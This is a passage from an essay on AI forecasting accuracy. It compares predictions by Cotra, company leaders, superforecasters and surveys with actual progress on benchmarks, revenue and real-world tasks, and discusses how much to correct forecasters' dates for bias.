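In the 2025 survey, revenue, a measure of real use, beat its forecast by far more than most benchmarks did. Cotra's forecasts for that year had the same pattern. The survey therefore gives only partial support to the claim, often made, that AI beats forecasts on benchmarks but arrives late in the real world.

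Her predictions for 2026 are a better test. In January she listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She checked these predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

AI was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics. Several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs that software could check. She thought the proofs met the spirit of her harder prediction, a paper fit for a top journal. Others doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write such a paper. Models had also finished two Pokémon games.

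In logistics, AI was roughly on schedule. She could find no documented case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she estimated that AI was becoming able to do the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Two AI models did much of the scoring, and they sometimes disagreed.

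A comment under *Self-driving car bets* suggests why revenue can grow quickly while agents still can't organise a party. The commenter expected companies to use AI as a supervised assistant long before it could replace a worker. Customers will pay for an assistant that finishes half a job. But a driverless taxi or an AI wedding planner is of little use until it can handle nearly everything, so forecasters should expect delays with systems like these. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google that AI is much less reliable on real research than on benchmarks fits this explanation.

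### Selection, definitions and incentives

Collections of famous predictions make forecasters look too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions" and finds that only one of the five settled so far came true. The four failures include the claim that radiologists would be obsolete and Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so Amodei's error was probably much smaller than the radiology one, but the Ledger counts both as misses.

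The State of AI Report (2026) is more systematic and has a better record. It grades its own predictions each year, and it counts 31 of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024 as right, 8 as partly right and 20 as wrong. But lists like these cannot show whether forecasters tend to expect events too early or too late. If someone predicts that an event will happen by 2030 and it happens in 2025, the prediction counts as right, even though the forecaster may have expected the event years later. Only predictions that set the date too early count as wrong. Forecasts of a score or a revenue figure can be too high or too low, so they are better evidence of bias.

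Even careful forecasters can misremember their predictions. In early 2023 Christiano recalled that his 60% forecast had required driverless cars to cover about half the commutes in each city. In July he said it had not required that. He thought the stricter version would take about a year longer.

Company leaders have an incentive to announce early dates, which attract money and staff. Investors can fund a company without believing its dates. If working self-driving cars would make a company worth $100 billion, an investor who gives it a 10% chance of building them can still value it at $10 billion. Forecasters also face social pressure to give later dates. Several people had told Cotra that her 2026 forecasts were probably too optimistic, and critics accused the writer Benjamin Todd of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

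### How large a correction to make

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much too little progress. AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow, and so were Todd's own. Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast, and Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18.

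The right correction therefore depends on who made the forecast. A reader should usually move a chief executive's date later. *AI 2027* has also predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. A superforecaster's benchmark forecast should probably move earlier. The 2025 survey gives little reason to change the median benchmark forecast of people who follow AI closely, but it suggests they should be less certain about revenue. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals for revenue contained the result, compared with 70–87% on the benchmarks.

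The correction should also apply only to the part of the forecast that the record covers. Suppose a forecaster expects full AI R&D automation in four years, with checkable skills taking the first two years and research judgement the other two. If AI has been reaching her easily checked milestones 1.4 times as fast as she predicted, she has evidence of bias only about the first two years. Her new wait is 2/1.4 + 2, or about 3.4 years, which is seven months shorter. Dividing the whole wait by 1.4 would make it about 2.9 years, or 14 months shorter.

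Even that correction may be too large, because most of the recent evidence comes from one unusually fast period. Someone who had corrected for the slow year after GPT-4 would have moved their dates later just before progress sped up. If the forecaster attributes half of the 40% to her own bias and the rest to the period, her forecast moves only about four months earlier.

For benchmarks, she may do better starting from the trend than adjusting her intuition. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the trend, and even their median forecast showed no clear advantage over it. METR's trend was still too low for 2026, so she also needs a wide range around it. Past records help her much less with the date of AGI. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss, but the failure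 of one very early date doesn't show whether most AGI forecasts are too early or too late.
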